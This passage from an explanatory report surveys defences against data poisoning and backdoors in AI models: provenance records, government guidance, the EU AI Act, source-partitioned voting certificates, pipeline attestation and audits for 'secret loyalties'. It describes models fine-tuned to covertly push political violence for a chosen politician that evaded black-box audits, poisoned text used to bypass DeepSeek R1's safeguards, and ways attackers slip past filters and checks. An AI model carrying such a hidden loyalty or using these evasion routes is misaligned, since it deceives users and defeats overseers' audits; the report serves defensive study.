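Dataset records describe the data in more detail. Croissant, a machine-readable format that the industry group MLCommons introduced in 2024, describes a dataset's files, structure and licence, and can include a hash for each file. Hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate Croissant records automatically, so hundreds of thousands of datasets have one. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published standards with fields for the data's origin, collection date and method, and permitted uses.

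Per-file hashes in such a record would expose expired-domain poisoning, but not poison that was there from the start. For synthetic data like that in *Phantom Transfer*, a useful record would name the model that generated the data and include the full prompt. An attacker would omit the prompt, but a buyer could notice the omission and ask about it.

### Official guidance

In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on securing the data used to train and run AI systems. According to ExecutiveGov, its measures against poisoning include verifying provenance during data collection and applying quality controls. The guidance also recommends using hashes to detect changes to stored data, and digital signatures to authenticate revisions. It is voluntary, and because it concerns data, it offers little protection against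 someone who edits a model's weights.

The NIST taxonomy of attacks used in earlier sections describes the threats and known defences but sets no requirements. NIST's SP 800-218A, from 2024, adapts the agency's secure software practices to generative AI. It advises developers to analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, and to track the provenance of training data when it is known. Limiting tracking to data of known provenance is realistic, but it exempts much of the web text in a pretraining corpus.

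The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for AI to be secure by design in national security and other safety-critical uses, and for agencies to share information about threats. The Atlantic Council recommends that organisations "know your supplier", which means checking that every company in the chain has practices for both conventional and AI-specific risks. This is probably the most realistic advice for many buyers, who can ask how a supplier examines its training data even though they cannot examine it themselves.

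### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further by making some protection against poisoning a legal duty. Under Article 15, high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or medical devices, must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", the Act's term for manipulating pre-trained components used in training.

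These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. An amending law moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 15 requires measures, not proof that a model has no backdoor, which would be impossible to supply for many networks. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for argument about which measures are needed. A provider who downloads a base model would have good reason to check its signature and scan it, since the article describes poisoned components. The reference to unauthorised third parties applies less clearly if the provider, or an employee with legitimate access, planted the backdoor.

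Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template, they list the largest web domains by amount of scraped text, normally the top 10%. A buyer can learn from such a summary that a developer relied heavily on a dubious site, but not that the training data included 250 poisoned documents from small sites.

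## Combining checks on the model, the data and the pipeline

A poisoning certificate assumes that an attacker corrupted no more than a set number of samples, such as 24, but does not prove it. Records of where the data came from can supply this limit, because they show how many suppliers contributed and which of them the developer has reason to trust. The certificate then calculates what the remaining suppliers could do to the model, which the records cannot show.

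### A vote by source

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a classifier on records from 400 sources, such as hospitals. It divides the data into 250 partitions, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote, as in the certificates described earlier. It keeps all the records from a source in the same partition, with two sources in each of 150 partitions and one in each of the other 100.

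Assigning whole sources to partitions makes the poisoning budget count sources instead of records. If a hash of each record determined its partition, a hospital with 10,000 records could affect almost every model. Assigning partitions by hospital name limits the hospital to one model, however many records it adds, alters or deletes.

On one input, 140 models vote for the winning answer and 90 for the runner-up, which would win a tie. The answer therefore stays the same even if any 24 sources are corrupted. Suppose the company trusts 380 sources and has authenticated them, meaning it has verified who sent the records. An attacker who controls the other 20 can move at most 20 votes, which leaves 120 against 110, so they cannot change this prediction even if the input contains a trigger they planted.

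That conclusion depends on several conditions that the vote cannot check.

| Condition | Check that supports it |
|---|---|
| The 380 authenticated sources sent honest records | Vetting of each supplier |
| Nobody altered the records after a source sent them | The source's own signature or hash |
| The company fixed the assignment in advance, and the run followed it | A published commitment, then a proof of training or an attested run |
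| The 250 models did not start from a shared pretrained model | The same proof, if it covers the starting weights |
| The trainer did not choose the random seeds | Seeds that the trainer and a verifier create together |
| The deployed files are the ones the run produced | A signature, and hashes that match the training record |

The suppliers' honesty is the hardest condition to support with evidence, because no cryptographic test exists for it. Authentication shows that a hospital sent the records, but an employee may have changed them first.

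Suppose five of the 380 trusted sources are dishonest and work with the 20 doubtful ones. They can control up to 25 models and tie the vote at 115 each, and the runner-up wins the tie. The company gets no warning, because its certificate still covers 24 sources and its list has only 20 doubtful ones.

The company can guard against this mistake by putting all 20 doubtful sources into one partition, where they control only one vote. With the same 140 votes to 90, the answer would stay the same even if 23 of the trusted sources were also dishonest. But only one model in 250 would learn from the doubtful sources, so leaving them out would be nearly as good. As a compromise, the company can spread them over five partitions, and the answer would still hold if up to 19 of the trusted sources were dishonest.

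Checks can also interfere with one another. Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, which stops the trainer from choosing it freely. If all 250 models used that seed, one source could change every model by altering a single record, so the certificate would no longer hold. The company would have to derive each model's seed from that model's partition, or use seeds that do not depend on the data.

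### Which checks cover which attacks

In the table below, "covers" means the check exposes or blocks the attack when everyone carries out the check properly. "Conditional" means it does so only under a further assumption.

| Attack | Vote by source | Data filter | Proof of training | Signature | Model scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider poisons an unauthenticated source | Conditional | Conditional | Misses | Misses | Conditional |
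| An authenticated source sends poison | Conditional | Conditional | Misses | Misses | Conditional |
| The trainer adds unlisted data or edits the weights | Misses | Misses | Covers | Misses | Conditional |
| Someone hides an attack in the training code | Misses | Misses | Conditional | Misses | Conditional |
| The trainer tampers with the random numbers | Misses | Misses | Conditional | Misses | Misses |
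| The base model already has a backdoor | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Conditional |
| Someone replaces the released file | Misses | Misses | Conditional | Covers | Conditional |

The vote works only if the number of affected partitions stays within the margin, and a data filter works only if the poison looks unusual. A proof of training exposes malicious code only if somebody reads the code, chosen random numbers only if the proof also covers an independent seed, and a replaced file only if the user compares hashes. A scan has to test for the right kind of trigger and behaviour, but it is the only check in the table that could reveal a backdoor in the base model.

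The checks can do more together than the table's separate columns show, because one check can limit an attacker to methods that another might detect. The white-box undetectable backdoors described earlier require a trainer to set the weights or tamper with the random numbers. A proof of training with an independent seed rules out both. A malicious trainer would then have to hide the attack in the listed data or code, where an inspector can look for it. If the attack is in the data, the known proofs of undetectability would not apply, though a scanner could still miss it.

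### Filtering by source

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses records of where data came from to find poisoned data before training. Earlier systems had mainly used such records to investigate damage afterwards. The paper's filter groups the training data by a feature such as the device or account it came from. For each group, it trains one model with the group and one without, then tests both on a small set of trusted data. If the model trained without the group does better, the filter removes the group. A whole group usually changes a model more than a single data point does, so its effect is easier to detect.

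The researchers simulated networks of devices that sent data to a simple two-class classifier. With 10 records per device and a fifth of the devices compromised, accuracy was 50.1% with no defence, no better than guessing. The filter raised it to 75.4%, and removing exactly the poisoned records raised it to 90.5%. An older method that judged records individually reached 50.6%.

Filtering by source can also lower accuracy, because one false alarm removes all of an honest device's data. With 50 records per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, the filter reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%. Against one kind of poison, it needed at least 120 trusted records before it helped.

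A developer with no trusted records has to leave each source's records out of the test data while the filter evaluates that source. Otherwise, a bad source's own records can hide the harm it does. In a small simulation, Baracaldo and colleagues removed a bad source's records from the training data but left them in the test data, and measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, so the source appeared useful. When they removed the records from both, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%.

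All of these attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy. A backdoor usually leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so a filter that compares accuracy would be unlikely to remove the source that planted it. The method also relies on sources acting independently. If two sources send the same poison, removing either one alone may change little. A vote by source avoids both problems, because its certificate covers any behaviour and counts each colluding source separately.

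### Records of the whole pipeline

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, a 2021 proposal, extended a system for authenticating photographs and videos to machine learning. Its manifests cover datasets, training software and models together. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, went further and built a prototype that works as follows:

1. Hash every dataset, model and settings file that enters or leaves a stage of the pipeline.
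2. Run the stage inside secure hardware, which signs a record linking the inputs to the outputs.
3. Include in each new record the hashes of the records for its inputs, so that the records form a chain from the raw data to the deployed model.
4. Store the records in a log that allows additions but no deletions.
5. Before the next stage uses a file, check the signatures, the hashes and as much of the chain as the user's policy demands.

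In two case studies, the researchers fine-tuned the small language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training, and storing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. The researchers describe these performance tests as preliminary. They staged no attacks, so their claim that Atlas would detect tampering rests on an analysis of its design.

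That analysis assumes that the people who run the log and check the records are honest. It also excludes physical attacks on the hardware, which a dishonest trainer could attempt. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that attestation is still difficult to support on graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models.

Atlas checks each file against a list of known good hashes, so a dataset that was already poisoned when somebody listed it will pass every later check. Atlas also doesn't calculate how much harm a bad source could do. To calculate that, a developer could split the data by source, train a model on each partition and combine their predictions by vote, using Atlas to provide evidence that the run followed the assigned partitions.

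### Why miss rates do not multiply

Reese and colleagues say that no single safeguard is enough, and recommend combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filters on the running model and continuous monitoring. This advice is sensible, but it is easy to overestimate what this combination achieves.

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses were independent, one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. Now suppose 2% of attacks come from insiders who can get around every check. The combined miss rate rises to about 2.1%, or 21 times as high. Reducing each check's miss rate on the other attacks from 10% to 1% would only lower the total to about 2.0%, because insiders account for nearly all of it.

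An engineer who can add data, approve code and sign releases is a shared point of failure, and so, in principle, is an executive who can order others to do these things. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* includes company executives among the people who might want a model to serve them secretly. Requiring approval from two people helps only if one of them can safely refuse.

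Checks can also share a technical weakness. If a developer uses the same language model to filter the training data and to audit the finished model, an attack that this language model cannot recognise may pass both. If an attacker extracts the signing key from a type of secure hardware, every record that depends on that hardware becomes doubtful. Triggers based on input length evade both word filters and phrase scanners.

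Attackers can choose their method after learning which checks a developer uses. The average detection rate then matters less than whether any available method gets past all the checks. The developer needs checks that depend on different people, suppliers and techniques, so that they are less likely to fail together. For example, an outside verifier could contribute to the random seed and keep a copy of the data commitment that nobody at the company can change.

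### What each party can check

The developer has the data, the code and the weights, so it can run far more checks than anyone else. If it suspects one supplier, it can train a second model without that supplier's data and compare the two. Hughes and colleagues found that such comparisons can reveal changes that ordinary tests miss. For each backdoored model, they fine-tuned a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples. Backdoors that made models hostile towards a topic or person changed their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10%. Scores on the other three benchmarks changed by only about 2.5%. But the developer also has the most to lose from reporting a backdoor, and it may employ the attacker.

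An outside auditor can be more independent, but how much it can check depends on the access the developer provides. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and the training data. A team that could only query the model failed, and most third-party auditors have only that level of access.

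Hughes and colleagues point out that even full access may come too late, because an attacker could already have deleted the poisoned data. A commitment to the dataset made before training would show that the data had changed, but not what the deleted documents contained.

Someone who downloads a model can check its signature, refuse file formats that can run code, scan the weights, and compare them with the base model's weights if those are public. The downloader cannot interview the data suppliers or repeat the training. Signed records like those from Atlas would let the downloader verify some of the developer's claims without seeing the data. The downloader would need all 250 models to use a vote by source.

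### Language models need a different combination

The vote by source is impractical for pretraining large language models, because withstanding even a modest amount of poisoning would require hundreds of separately pretrained models. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model would all inherit any backdoor it had.

It is also unclear what should count as a source. Anyone can register a web domain, so if each domain counts as one source, an attacker can create as many as needed. If a developer accepted at most 10 documents from each domain, an attacker could still plant 250 by using 25 domains. A single domain can also host the work of millions of unrelated people, as code-sharing sites do. Authenticating most of the web is unrealistic, and discarding the unauthenticated part would leave much less text to train on.

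For these models, it makes more sense to use the results of one search to guide another. If a scanner reconstructs a suspicious phrase, the developer can look for it in the training data. If the phrase appears in 250 documents from newly registered sites, each time followed by the behaviour it now causes, that would be strong evidence that somebody planted it. If the phrase doesn't appear in the data, the scanner may have found an accidental weakness or an ordinary jailbreak, although someone could also have edited the weights. A commitment to the dataset would let an auditor verify that the developer searched the data used in training.

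The search can also start from the data. If a filter finds a group of odd documents, the developer can test the phrases in them on the finished model. This avoids the hardest part of scanning, guessing the trigger without clues. Neither search would help much against poison that contains no recognisable trigger or behaviour, such as the data in *Phantom Transfer*.

### Auditing for hidden loyalties

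Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, and has not disclosed this. The model might act only on a fixed trigger, as an ordinary backdoor does, or decide when and how to help the principal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that loyalties to institutional leaders could help a small group seize power, and called for tests of existing defences.

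Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran one such test, covering both the model and its data, in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage political violence and other extreme acts when a user's views suggested that such acts would benefit a chosen politician. The models did so in about 70% of relevant conversations, but almost never for other politicians.

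The researchers then tried five ways to expose each model's loyalty, including asking it directly and starting an answer for it to complete. None worked when the auditor did not know which politician the model was loyal to, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty. When the auditor did know the politician, the best result on the three main models was 17%. Without knowing the politician, an automated auditing program also could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones.

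Inspecting the data was more successful. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, took 100 at random from each mixture and asked a language model to rate how worrying they were.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations with the highest rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations respectively, so probably fewer than half of them received the highest rating. Finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. But the poison was far more common than in the pretraining attacks, and it was openly harmful.

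A more complicated loyalty may need more poisoned data, which would be easier to find by inspection. With the same training method, a fixed-phrase backdoor worked every time after 896 training examples. The loyalty reached 70% only with the full set of about 60,000 conversations, though many of these were examples of when not to act.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose four kinds of defense against such loyalties: securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the model and monitoring it in use. They cite the case of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories. By their account, the developers of DeepSeek R1 then trained the model on this text, which let users bypass its safeguards. Their source was co-written by the researcher himself, so it is weaker evidence than an independent investigation.

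For a government chatbot, a combined audit on these lines might work as follows:

1. Review the logs for anyone who could change the data, code or weights without a second person's approval, including senior managers.
2. Trace the fine-tuning data to its suppliers, and read the examples that concern politicians, companies or countries with a motive to interfere.
3. Test how the model treats each likely principal, and repeat the same tests with similar people or organisations that have no obvious motive.
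4. Check that the deployed file matches the audited one, and monitor its answers for the same kinds of favouritism.

The comparisons in step 3 are essential because ordinary models can look loyal too, which makes a difference between rates more informative than any single rate. When Lamerton and Roger gave their auditing program both the politician and the activating condition, the smallest model appeared loyal in 40% of conversations, but the same model before fine-tuning appeared loyal in 70%. In another test, the 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for the intended politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four alternatives.

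An auditor cannot determine a developer's intent from a model's behaviour alone. One widely used xAI model regularly consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. An auditor with the training data could look for examples that taught the behaviour, but one who could only query the model could not check xAI's explanation.

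A thorough audit of 200 possible principals and 50 activating conditions would have to test 10,000 combinations. At 20 conversations each, that makes 200,000 conversations, not counting comparisons with an untrained model. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical without a way to pick the likeliest candidates, and the data audit could provide one. If a supplier has links to a particular company, the auditor can test for loyalty to that company first.

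Developers also have reasons to keep their data and filters secret. Both are commercially valuable, and an attacker who knows how a filter works can write poison that passes it, as the attackers do in a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne. Hashes and zero-knowledge proofs can show that the developer used a particular dataset without revealing it, but nobody can find a suspicious conversation from its hash. An auditor therefore has to read at least some of the data under a confidentiality agreement, and the public has to trust the auditor.

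A more serious objection is that passing many checks may create false confidence. A model that learned a hidden loyalty from the listed data could still have a valid signature, a valid proof of training and a clean scan, and an agency that received it might conclude that it has no such loyalty. The auditor should therefore report each result with the conditions it depends on, such as the number of suppliers assumed to be honest.

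Banerjee and Aarne recommend that US intelligence agencies test developers' infrastructure and that private security companies try to poison frontier models. If the defenders did not know what the attackers had planted, these exercises could measure how often an attack gets past all the checks, including when the checks fail for the same reason.
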